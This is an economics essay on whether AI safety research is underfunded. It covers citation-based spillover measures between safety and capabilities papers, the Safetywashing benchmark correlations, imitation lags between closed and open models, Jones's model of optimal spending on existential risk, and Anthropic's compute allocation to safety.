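Silva had a second language model, from a different company, repeat the sorting on a sample. The two models chose the same class for 95% of papers. The kappa was 0.85, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. The models agreed less on whether safety or ethics was an important aim of a paper or just a side note, with 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.46. Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if most papers belong to one class, as they did here. A measure less sensitive to this imbalance gave 0.79. One author also reviewed 131 disagreements between the models and agreed with the main model in 96 of them.

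Both models had the same instructions, so a high kappa shows that they applied one definition consistently, but not that other researchers would choose it. To test this, Silva matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research. Only 27.3% were safety research under Silva's narrower definition. Another 31.0% were about reliability, 32.1% general machine learning and 9.6% ethics.

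A citation study should therefore measure how often independent sorters agree when they use the same definition. It should also repeat the comparison with at least one other published definition. If safety papers are cited more than capabilities papers under one definition but less under the other, the result depends on the definition.

### Choosing citations and controls

The study should drop citations from a paper's own authors and from anyone at the same organisation, as one version of the patent study did. An AI researcher may belong to both a university and a company, and some databases don't record where every author works. It would therefore be safest to drop a citation whenever the two papers share any organisation, and to check whether papers with missing affiliations change the result.

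The regression could follow the patent study:

**expected citations = exp(β × safety + γ × mixed + baseline + controls)**

"Safety" and "mixed" are each 1 for papers in that class and 0 for all others, so β compares safety papers with capabilities papers, and γ compares mixed papers with capabilities papers. Each combination of year and subject has its own baseline, whereas the patent study used a baseline for each combination of patent office, year and sector.

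The comparison should also control for the authors' organisations. *AI safety*, a data page from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists an average of 99.7 citations for safety articles with Microsoft authors and 27.5 for those from the Technical University of Munich. Some of that gap may reflect better research, but some probably reflects Microsoft's fame. Using a separate baseline for each organisation would mean comparing Microsoft's safety papers with its own capabilities papers.

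Citations can also depend on the type of paper. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) studied papers on the safety of large language models and found that those introducing a benchmark (a standard test) were less influential on average than the others. Among papers on jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules), however, benchmark papers scored higher on some measures, including citation density. Controlling for whether a paper introduces a benchmark would keep this from distorting the comparison.

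### Controlling for a field's age and growth

Growth is a bigger problem in AI than in the patent data. The number of safety papers in Silva's sample rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that safety and robustness grew fastest among AI topics, in both papers and citations.

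Silva's yearly totals show how much a field's growth alone could raise its citation counts. Suppose every paper cites one earlier paper from its own field, picked at random from the sample. The 580 safety papers from 2024 would spread their citations over 320 earlier ones, and the 1,282 from 2025 over 900. A safety paper from 2023 would then receive, on average, 580 ÷ 320 + 1,282 ÷ 900, or about 3.2 citations, by the end of 2025. The same calculation for all AI papers in the sample gives about 0.8. Safety papers would seem nearly four times as influential, even though every later author had learned the same amount from earlier work.

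Capabilities topics grow quickly too, and at different speeds. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the number of papers grew faster after 2015 in all five subfields it studied. A comparison of safety and capabilities citations should therefore calculate expected citations for each narrow topic, using the later papers that could cite a paper and the earlier papers they could cite instead.

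The age of a topic needs a separate control, such as the number of years since the first paper on it. That date is debatable for AI safety. Roytburg and Miller trace the technical research agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review that defines the field more broadly, found increasing growth in publications since 2016. But many robustness papers belong to an older engineering tradition, so dating each topic separately is better than using one start date for the whole field.

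As with patents, controlling for growth removes some real spillovers, so the study should report estimates with and without the control.

### Recording where citations come from

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues could add up citations from all later patents because they wanted to know which research other inventors learned more from. For AI safety, the total isn't enough. The table shows hypothetical citation counts for 100 safety papers in two cases, and for 1,000 capabilities papers.

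| Cited papers | Citations from safety papers | Citations from capabilities papers | Total | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 safety papers, case A | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 safety papers, case B | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 capabilities papers | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 10 |

All three groups receive 10 citations per paper, so comparing citation counts would show no difference. But in case A, nine-tenths of the citations to safety papers come from other safety researchers, while in case B, four-fifths come from people trying to make AI systems more capable.

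What these citations are worth depends on the effect of the later research. Suppose each citation from a safety paper represents 3 units of avoided harm, and each citation from a capabilities paper represents 1 unit of added harm. The value per paper is then:

- safety, case A: 9 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 26
- safety, case B: 2 × 3 − 8 × 1 = −2
- capabilities: 0.5 × 3 − 9.5 × 1 = −8

In case B, the spillovers from safety research are slightly harmful on balance, although the total number of citations is the same as in case A. If more capable AI were beneficial instead, with each citation from a capabilities paper worth 1 unit, the three values would be 28, 14 and 11. People who disagree about the dangers of AI could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the spillovers in case B are good.

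The bottom row also shows ideas moving from capabilities research to safety research. Safety researchers use better models and training methods too, so some capabilities research benefits safety. In this example, that benefit is small, at half a citation per paper.

The raw flows depend on the size of each field. Capabilities researchers write many more papers, so they will make many of the citations to almost anything. To correct for this, compare the citations between two fields with the number we would expect if authors ignored the boundary:

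**ratio = (citations from field X to field Y × all citations) ÷ (all citations made by X × all citations received by Y)**

In case B, capabilities papers make 10,300 of the 11,000 citations, and safety papers receive 1,000. The ratio for capabilities papers citing safety papers is (800 × 11,000) ÷ (10,300 × 1,000), or 0.85, compared with 0.11 in case A. Capabilities papers make 80% of the citations to safety papers in case B, which is a little less than their 94% share of all citations would predict. The ratio is better for judging how separate the fields are, while the raw flow of citations is better for judging the consequences.

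A citation from a capabilities paper to a safety paper can mean that a team used the safety method to build a stronger model, adopted it as a safeguard, or only mentioned it in the introduction. The people sorting the papers should read a random sample of the passages containing these citations and record which of the three applies. Otherwise, the study could count AI companies' adoption of safety research as a failure.

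An economist could also study how citations changed after a particular safety method appeared. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) estimates how deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, changed citations between fields of computer science. It marks the estimates where the groups being compared were already on different trends, because those are weaker evidence that deep learning caused the change. The same method could test whether learning from human feedback changed citations between safety and capabilities research.

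### What researchers have counted so far

Several groups have counted safety papers. None of them counted how many citations flow between safety and capabilities research.

| Source | Papers searched | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
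| Silva | 69,290 papers from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |

The figure for Roytburg and Miller leaves out 609 papers that matched both safety and ethics keywords. The two studies often picked different papers (the overlap was 27.3%), so the similarity between the last two shares is less reassuring than it looks.

The first row comes from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses a very broad definition of AI safety and a machine learning model that sometimes includes unrelated articles. The number of safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. In ETO's later data for 2019–2024, American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall.

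ETO also provides the closest figure to a safety citation premium. The average safety article had 28 citations, 75% more than the average AI article, which had 16. This isn't directly comparable to the 54% lead of clean patents over dirty ones, because it is a raw gap with no controls. The comparison group also includes all AI research, such as using AI to read medical scans, rather than only attempts to make AI more capable.

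The missing controls could bias the figure in either direction. If safety articles are newer on average, their lead will look too small. But ETO found that Chinese authors were less common in safety research than in AI research overall, and that safety articles averaged 48.1 citations with American authors and 35.5 with Chinese authors. If the average AI article is less likely to have American authors, differences in authors' countries could explain part of the safety lead.

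The figure also changes between editions. The previous edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, covered 2017–2022 and gave averages of 33 and 16, a lead of about 106%. The two editions share five of their six years. Many new articles with few citations could explain some of the fall. But the American share of the most cited safety articles also dropped from 58% to 44%. That is a large drop for one extra year of data, and it suggests that the database or the sorting may have changed as well.

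There is some evidence that safety research influences a wide range of fields. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* found that papers on the safety of language models influenced more than four scientific fields on average, including a few in the arts and materials science. This measure is similar to a patent's generality, but it doesn't show whether the later work made AI systems safer or more capable.

### Whether safety research also raises capabilities

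*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether benchmarks promoted as measures of safety mostly measure how capable a model is. In the paper, "safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capabilities as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a capabilities score based on its results in 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so a single score captured about 71% of the variation between the 26 chat models they studied. They then calculated the correlation between this score and the models' results on safety benchmarks:

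| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
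| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the average correlation among the capabilities tests was 67.5%. By that standard, the first four benchmarks hardly differ from tests of capability. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so researchers couldn't have fixed that problem just by building larger models. *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a post that accompanied the paper, reports that around half of the benchmarks the researchers examined were highly correlated with capabilities.

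Small choices, such as which measure of calibration to use, could change the result. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with language models' accuracy, while another had only a 20.1% correlation. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell in advance which benchmarks are separate from capabilities and have to test each one.

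The models are now old, with Llama-3 among the strongest, so the exact correlations may not hold for current systems. The comparison also mixes models from different dates. Newer models tend to be more capable, and companies may also have given them more safety training, so safety scores could rise with capabilities even if neither caused the other. Correlations with the computing power used in training were similar, but this doesn't solve the problem, because newer models were usually trained with more computing power too.

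More importantly, the study tests whether more capable models score better on safety, not whether safety research makes models more capable. To test that, researchers would need to train two copies of a model, one with a safety method and one without, and compare both on capabilities tests. Ren and colleagues cite some earlier methods that made models more robust without necessarily making them generally more capable.

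Their results are still useful for sorting papers. If a paper's only evidence of progress is a better score on TruthfulQA, the sorters should need further evidence before putting it in the safety class, even if it is presented as safety research in the abstract.

Evidence on whether ideas pass from safety research to capabilities research comes mostly from individual cases. *Interpretability externalities case study* discusses H3, a language model design that drew on interpretability research. Concern about H3 helped prompt an online debate about whether researchers should publish interpretability findings. But one participant in the discussion of H3 argued that the case shouldn't change anyone's mind much either way. Most attempts to improve language models by building in extra structure haven't lasted, though the few exceptions, such as the attention mechanism, have been very important.

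If so, the average number of citations is a poor guide to the effect of safety research on capabilities. One interpretability paper might change how everybody builds the best models, even if a thousand before it contributed nothing to them. The study should look at the most cited papers separately and trace how later developers used them.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that interpretability has already helped more than this. Researchers studied attention in language models, including why some words attract an unusual amount of it, and their findings led to many fundamental improvements. Much of this was informal analysis by people trying to fix a model. The flow from the mixed class to capabilities looks large if we count this work as interpretability, but would look small if we counted only papers from researchers who call their field interpretability.

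*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* looked at ideas moving the other way, from capabilities to safety, by scoring safety papers on how much they depended on advances in capabilities. Papers on theory had a median score of 1, and those on evaluations and benchmarks had a median of 3. The quarter of papers with the most citations for their age had a median of 3, compared with 2 overall, and 7.3% of them depended on the most advanced models, compared with 2.7% overall. The overall share fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, so the field doesn't seem to be becoming more reliant on the latest systems.

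These scores are judgements about each paper and don't measure how much a particular capabilities paper contributed. They do suggest that a citation study would find a substantial flow of knowledge from capabilities to safety. They also suggest checking whether the most cited safety papers are popular partly because they use impressive models, since some of their citations would then reflect the model rather than the safety idea.

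### How the design could fail

AI companies keep some of their research secret, and a citation count can't include citations from papers they don't release. If a company uses a published safety method to train a better model and doesn't say how, knowledge has flowed from safety to capabilities, but a citation count won't include it. This undercount gets worse if safety researchers hold back the findings most likely to help capabilities, because the papers they do publish will then look harmless.

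The first sign would be that a company publishes fewer capabilities papers while still releasing better models. An economist could compare the flows before and after the company started publishing less, and see whether they change most in the subjects it works on. She could also ask the company's researchers which outside papers they used, as Roach and Cohen did for patents. Without such a survey, the measured flow from safety to capabilities is probably too low.

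Some safety researchers publish on websites such as the Alignment Forum, which most citation databases cover poorly or not at all. *Unintentional AI safety research* suggests that a significant share of safety results may appear on these sites. Leaving out these posts could make safety research look less influential than it is, and would affect some topics much more than others.

Silva's counts may reflect this problem. The conference papers include 761 on interpretability but only 14 on scheming and deception, two on controlling systems that might resist their developers, and one on biological risks. Silva takes this as a sign that peer-reviewed research neglects the catastrophic risks that people use to justify the field. That may be partly right, but the sample leaves out preprints, workshops and industry reports, and the same pattern would appear if researchers on those topics published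 elsewhere. The study could test this by counting how often safety papers cite web pages and adding the most cited posts to the sample. If the result for a topic changes sharply, a count of papers alone is not reliable for that topic.

A few dozen researchers who all know each other can give every paper in their group a respectable citation count by citing one another. Removing citations from the same organisation doesn't fix this when the group is spread over several universities and companies. A score like PatentRank may not help much either, because when members cite mainly each other, most of the credit from their citations stays within the group.

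The AI safety community seems fairly closed, at least to AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one of the two fields, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them. They used co-authorship because they considered citations a noisy sign of who influences whom. But co-authorship has no direction, so it can't show whether safety research helps capabilities research or the reverse. They also compared safety only with ethics, so their figures don't show how closed safety is to capabilities researchers.

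Closed groups should be detectable from citations, because their authors will often cite people who cite them back, and a small number of authors will account for most of a paper's citations. The study could drop citations between people who have ever written a paper together, and then between people who share a co-author. If safety papers lose most of their citation lead, that lead came from a social circle. Dropping these citations will also remove some real learning, since people learn from their friends.

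Choosing papers from well-known safety organisations would make this worse. *What holds AI safety together?* maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers, and a commenter estimated that adding the papers listed by several more organisations would bring the total to 400 or 500. A study that starts with all AI papers and then sorts them is less likely to cover only one group of safety researchers.

If funders offer money for safety research, some researchers will describe the capabilities work they were already doing as safety research. Their papers will then be counted as safety papers, and when capabilities researchers cite them, safety research will seem to help capabilities more than it does.

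If researchers were relabelling capabilities work as safety work to attract funding, their use of safety language would jump soon after a large funding programme opened, while their methods and tests would change little. An economist could check for this by comparing the same authors' papers before and after the programme was announced. She could also have sorters classify each paper twice, once from the abstract and once from the methods and results with every mention of safety removed. Papers classified as safety on the first reading and capabilities on the second may have been relabelled.

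A changed label doesn't prove that a researcher was seeking money. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research, Silva classified nearly a third as general machine learning, partly because some used safety words in a different technical sense. Researchers can also have the opposite incentive, to call a safety method a performance improvement so that a product team will adopt it. The second reading would also identify these papers, because their label would change from capabilities to safety.

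## Estimating how far AI safety research is underfunded

Comparing citations to safety and capabilities papers would measure only knowledge spillovers, one term of the accounting identity. To estimate how far AI safety research is underfunded, we also need the private return, rivals' lost profits and harm avoided for both kinds of research. Harm avoided is the hardest of the four to measure and can easily outweigh the others.

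### What companies earn from safety research

Companies fund some safety research because customers pay for the results. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises an interview in which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. A bank, for example, won't let a chatbot move money if a stranger can get it to empty an account.

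Outsiders can't tell how much this work earns. In a 2026 draft prospectus for its first public sale of shares, Anthropic called the returns on safety investments unclear and didn't disclose how much it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic was more definite about capabilities and said in the draft that new models drive customer usage and revenue.

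Capabilities research therefore probably earns more on average. But the private return on the next dollar could still be similar in both fields, because companies move money to whichever earns more.

### Imitation speed as a measure of spillovers

If competitors quickly match a company's new model, they have probably learned something from it. The time they take is a rough proxy for knowledge spillovers from capabilities research.

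Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, estimated this delay in May 2026. It compared closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model so far and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that model. Open models were four months behind on average. The delay rises to six months if an open model must score strictly higher to count as having caught up.

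Other estimates are similar or a little longer. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, estimates that the gap has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a gap of six to seven months as of October 2026.

Suppose that a better model stays useful for two years (an invented figure) and that competitors match it after four months. The developer then has it to itself for a sixth of its useful life. This suggests that spillovers from capabilities research are large, but the proxy has several weaknesses:

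- **It doesn't separate learning from independent work.** Competitors might have reached the same level without the leader's example, by buying more chips or having the same ideas.
- **It measures time rather than money.** Four months could be worth a great deal in one market and very little in another, and imitators also pay for their own research.
- **It depends on the tests.** Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. Both would make the true gap longer. Interconnects adds that the tests use simple set-ups, without the coding tools that the models were trained to use.
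- **It covers only capabilities.** There doesn't seem to be a similar estimate of how quickly companies adopt each other's safety methods.

The last weakness matters most for comparing the two fields. Safety methods might spread faster than capabilities because researchers publish a larger share of them, or more slowly because competitors have less reason to copy them.

### Competition and overspending on capabilities

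A company that releases a better model takes some of its customers from competitors, and this business stealing may lead companies to do too much capabilities research. The estimates of business stealing among listed American companies don't cover AI research separately.

Competition seems to push AI companies hard. In Gilson (2026), an interview for Stanford's business school, the economist Charles Jones compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company reasons that the others will carry on whatever it does, so it may as well race too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's full prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

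Safety research can also take customers from competitors, for example when a company wins a contract because its model is more reliable. Rivals probably lose less from safety research than from capabilities research, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### How large the harm term has to be

Citations, imitation speed and profits don't measure avoided harm. We can still calculate how large the avoided harm must be to change which field should get the next dollar of funding.

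Suppose that the last $100 spent in each field earns companies $15 a year. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Yearly return on $100 of research | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Private return | $15 | $15 |
| Knowledge spillovers | $20 | $40 |
| Rivals' lost profits | −$2 | −$10 |
| Social return before harm | $33 | $45 |

Capabilities research leads by $12, but safety research would lead by $13 if its spillovers were $45 instead of $20. The evidence on imitation and citations doesn't rule out either figure, so knowledge spillovers alone could favour either field.

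The harm term reverses the ranking if it favours safety research by more than:

**break-even = (capabilities spillovers − capabilities rivals' losses) − (safety spillovers − safety rivals' losses)**

In the table, this is (40 − 10) − (20 − 2) = $12 a year for each $100. The $12 can come from harm that safety research prevents, harm that capabilities research causes, or both.

### When safety research speeds up capabilities

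Some safety results, such as learning from human feedback, also make AI more capable. That is a benefit of safety research if more capable AI is good for the world, and a harm if more capable AI is dangerous.

To include both readings, suppose that $8 of the $20 in safety spillovers comes from better AI. Capabilities research creates $45 of value from better AI, which is its whole social return before harm. Suppose also that safety research directly prevents $5 of harm a year. The table shows what happens when each dollar of value from better AI also brings some harm:

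| Harm per dollar of value from better AI | Social return on safety research | Social return on capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| −$0.20 (better AI prevents harm) | $39.60 | $54 |
| $0 | $38 | $45 |
| $0.50 | $34 | $22.50 |
| $1 | $30 | $0 |

The ranking reverses at about 19 cents of harm per dollar. The more dangerous someone thinks capable AI is, the more they should subtract from the value of safety research, but they should subtract far more from the value of capabilities research. The speed-up would make safety research the worse choice only if a dollar of it advanced capabilities almost as much as a dollar of capabilities research did. That might be true of some projects, even if it isn't true of the field as a whole.

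The table also leaves out the harm done if safety research makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, which would give other safety researchers less time to prepare for them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how an AI company should divide its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed rule before it knows how well safety research works, but if safety research also advances capabilities, the loss becomes hard to predict.

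### Jones's model of optimal spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) tries to put a money value on the harm term. He asks how much the United States should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. His model takes AI development as given and leaves out profits and knowledge spillovers. In the main version, people care only about their own lives.

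The baseline uses these inputs:

- **Risk:** without any spending, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, at the end of a ten-year period.
- **Avoidable share:** spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- **Effectiveness:** spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part.
- **Value of life:** $10 million per person, the figure American agencies use for safety rules. This is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
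- **Discounting:** benefits lose about 1% of their value for each year people wait.

Jones's formula for the risk can be written as:

**remaining risk = unavoidable risk + avoidable risk × (1 − effectiveness)<sup>years of GDP spent</sup>**

With the baseline inputs, spending one year's GDP would leave a risk of 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5 = 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625%, so returns fall as spending rises. The country should keep spending until the last dollar spent saves lives worth a dollar.

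Before solving the full model, Jones gives a rule of thumb:

**mitigation spending ÷ consumption = elasticity × risk × value of life**

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones assumes it is at least 0.01, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

In the full model, the best amount to spend is much larger, at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Spending that much removes two-thirds of the avoidable risk and lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

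Optimal spending first rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the avoidable risk, optimal spending falls to 7.2% of GDP. If it would remove 80%, optimal spending is 12.5%, less than in the baseline, because a smaller budget removes most of the avoidable risk. If spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline, the country should spend nothing.

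### A problem with the published figures

The percentages in Jones's March 2025 draft appear too high, because the calculation includes ten years of risk reduction but only one year of cost.

Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost people almost four times what they gain. After ten years of waiting and discounting, the average person's remaining life is worth about 122 years of consumption. The avoidable risk is 0.5%, so removing all of it would be worth 0.5% × 122, or about 0.6 of a year's consumption, which is also the figure Jones gives. The spending would cost 1.58 years of consumption and remove only two-thirds of that risk.

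The table repeats the calculation with all ten years of cost included. The 5% risk is closer to what AI researchers expect. Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues (2024) of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

| Inputs | Jones's formula, share of GDP a year | With ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0% |
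| A year's GDP removes 20% of avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0% |
| Risk of 5% instead of 1% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Baseline, counting one future generation | 29.5% | 2.7% |

With the other baseline inputs unchanged, no spending is worthwhile unless the risk is above about 2.4%. The averages from the random runs would also fall, and more of the runs would give zero. The rule of thumb has the same problem. Its 1.8% becomes about 0.18% of GDP a year when spread over ten years.

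The zeros follow from the assumption that the first dollar is hardly more effective than the billionth, so they don't show that the first few billion dollars would be wasted. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so in the baseline the first $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 9 million.

Valuing the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives a total of $3,400 trillion. Ignoring discounting, the first $1 billion spent on safety research is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 3.4 million. If it removed a thousandth of a 1% risk, it would lower the chance by 1 in 100,000, which is worth $34 billion. Safety research is still small enough that cheap and useful projects may remain, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk.

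The same arithmetic applies to the choice between safety and capabilities research. In the invented example, each $100 spent on safety research instead of capabilities research had to reduce harm by $12 a year. For $1 billion, that is $120 million a year, or $1.2 billion over ten years. Lowering the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3 million would be enough.

### Counting other people's lives

People who care about others should be willing to spend more. Jones models this by adding one future generation, as large as the current population, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. That triples what is at stake and raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With ten years of cost included, optimal spending rises from zero to 2.7% of GDP.

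A later extension of the model uses foreign aid to estimate how much consumption governments will give up to save strangers' lives. Preventing extinction would save strangers too, and applying the same level of concern to it raises the rule of thumb from 1.8% to about 4% of GDP. Since the extension builds on Jones's 1.8%, it probably has the same problem with costs.

Both versions depend on a doubtful measure of how much people care. Jones chose the size of the future generation for illustration. Governments also give aid for diplomatic reasons, so aid budgets may not reflect how much voters value strangers' lives. And concern for strangers doesn't by itself favour AI safety, because funding vaccines might save more lives per dollar.

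Shulman and Thornley object to relying heavily on the interests of future people, because doing so would justify reducing extinction risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, which a democratic government couldn't accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Several other objections apply with or without future generations:

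- **The inputs are guesses.** Surveys show what researchers believe about the risk, not how large it is, and there is even less evidence about effectiveness.
- **The value of life comes from small risks.** People's choices about car safety or dangerous jobs may not show what they would pay to prevent everyone's death.
- **Research is only one way to reduce risk.** Jones's figure covers all spending on mitigation, which could include inspections, defences against engineered viruses or the cost of slowing AI down. The best budget for safety research could be much smaller.
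- **Other countries benefit too.** Each country has a reason to wait for others to pay, and a figure based only on American lives understates the benefit to the world.

Another model gives even larger numbers. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of the world's consumption every year, and they conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But the 87.5% is what people would pay to remove the risk completely, whether or not research could do that, so it isn't an estimate of how much to spend on research.

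### What is being spent now

No reliable total exists for spending on AI safety research. Growiec and Prettner quote an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, but that figure is now far out of date. The best recent figures come from Anthropic.

In September 2026, Anthropic began reporting how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because when work advanced safety and capabilities equally, it counted that work as capabilities. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds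 that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on people.

The available figures measure quite different things:

| Figure | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety share, one week in July 2026 | 6% | Compute for AI research, without salaries |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Research and serving customers |
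| Private AI investment in the United States, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Money put into AI companies, for any purpose |
| American public spending on AI, 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion | Contracts and grants for AI of all kinds |

The second figure comes from The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and the last two come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The $285.9 billion is a poor measure of spending on capabilities research, because AI companies also spend investors' money on sales, offices and serving customers.

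To turn Anthropic's 6% into dollars, we need to know how much of its compute goes to research. Gan reports that one leading AI company's 2026 accounts put at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers. If that company is Anthropic, and if all of that compute is for research, then in the first half of 2026:

- research compute = 0.73 × $8.95 billion = $6.5 billion
- safety = 0.06 × $6.5 billion = about $0.4 billion
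- capabilities and everything else = about $6.1 billion

At that rate, Anthropic spends about $0.8 billion a year on compute for safety research and $12 billion on compute for other research. The estimate is based on a single week just after the half-year. Compute not used for paying customers could also include compute for free users and internal tools, which would make the research total too high. Including salaries would raise both figures, probably the safety figure by a larger proportion.

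### The absolute shortfall

The absolute shortfall is the gap between what society should spend on safety and what it spends now. For the United States, we assume current spending is between $1 billion and $5 billion a year. The lower figure is slightly more than the estimate for Anthropic's compute alone, and the higher one allows for salaries, other companies, universities and public bodies.

| Basis for the best level of spending | Best spending a year | Shortfall a year |
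|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, with ten years of cost | $0 | None |
| Rule of thumb, with ten years of cost | $56 billion | $51–55 billion |
| Jones's published claim that at least 1% of GDP is usually justified | $310 billion | $305–309 billion |
| Baseline with one future generation, ten years of cost | About $820 billion | About $820 billion |
| Risk of 5%, ten years of cost | About $2.6 trillion | About $2.6 trillion |

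The model's estimates run from no shortfall to $2.6 trillion a year, which is too wide a range to set a budget from. They depend far more on the size of the risk and how much each dollar reduces it than on the uncertainty about current spending.

Some advocates are more confident about the shortfall. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) claims that funding is over a thousand times too low (an "OOM" is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten). The post gives Jones's range as 1–8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, although 8% of GDP would be about $2.5 trillion. If current spending is between $1 billion and $5 billion, even Jones's published 1% implies a budget 62 to 310 times as large.

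The upper figures are also far more than safety researchers could use soon. If a government offered $300 billion next year, much of the money would raise salaries or draw people out of other valuable research. Even the rule of thumb's $56 billion would be at least 11 times current spending under the same assumption, so funding would still have to grow gradually.

### The shortfall relative to capabilities research

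Safety research has a relative shortfall if society would gain by moving a dollar to it from capabilities research. Safety research can be underfunded without having a relative shortfall. In the invented example, when better AI causes no harm, the social return is 38% on safety research and 45% on capabilities research. Both are far above the 7% that Jones and Williams used for other investments, so both fields need more money, but the next dollar should go to capabilities. With 50 cents of harm per dollar of value, the return falls to 34% on safety and 22.5% on capabilities. Both fields are still underfunded, but the next dollar should now go to safety. With $1 of harm per dollar of value, capabilities research is overfunded, because companies earn 15% on it and society gains nothing.

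Nobody has measured the harm per dollar, so researchers and companies have used judgement to propose what share of resources should go to safety. Gan cites two such proposals. Bengio and colleagues (2024) call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to one branch of safety research over four years.

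Anthropic's research compute is estimated at about $13 billion a year. One third of that would be $4.4 billion, and 20% would be $2.6 billion. The current figure is $0.8 billion, so the relative shortfall at this one company would be between $1.8 billion and $3.6 billion a year. The lower end is only illustrative, because OpenAI's pledge wasn't a yearly share of its research compute.

A company could take the extra compute from capabilities research or from serving its customers. Gan compares the two sources over an imagined 18-month period in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. At the start, half the compute goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Taking compute from customers reduces the service they get now. Taking it from capabilities research delays better models, but gives safety researchers more time before each new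 capability arrives.

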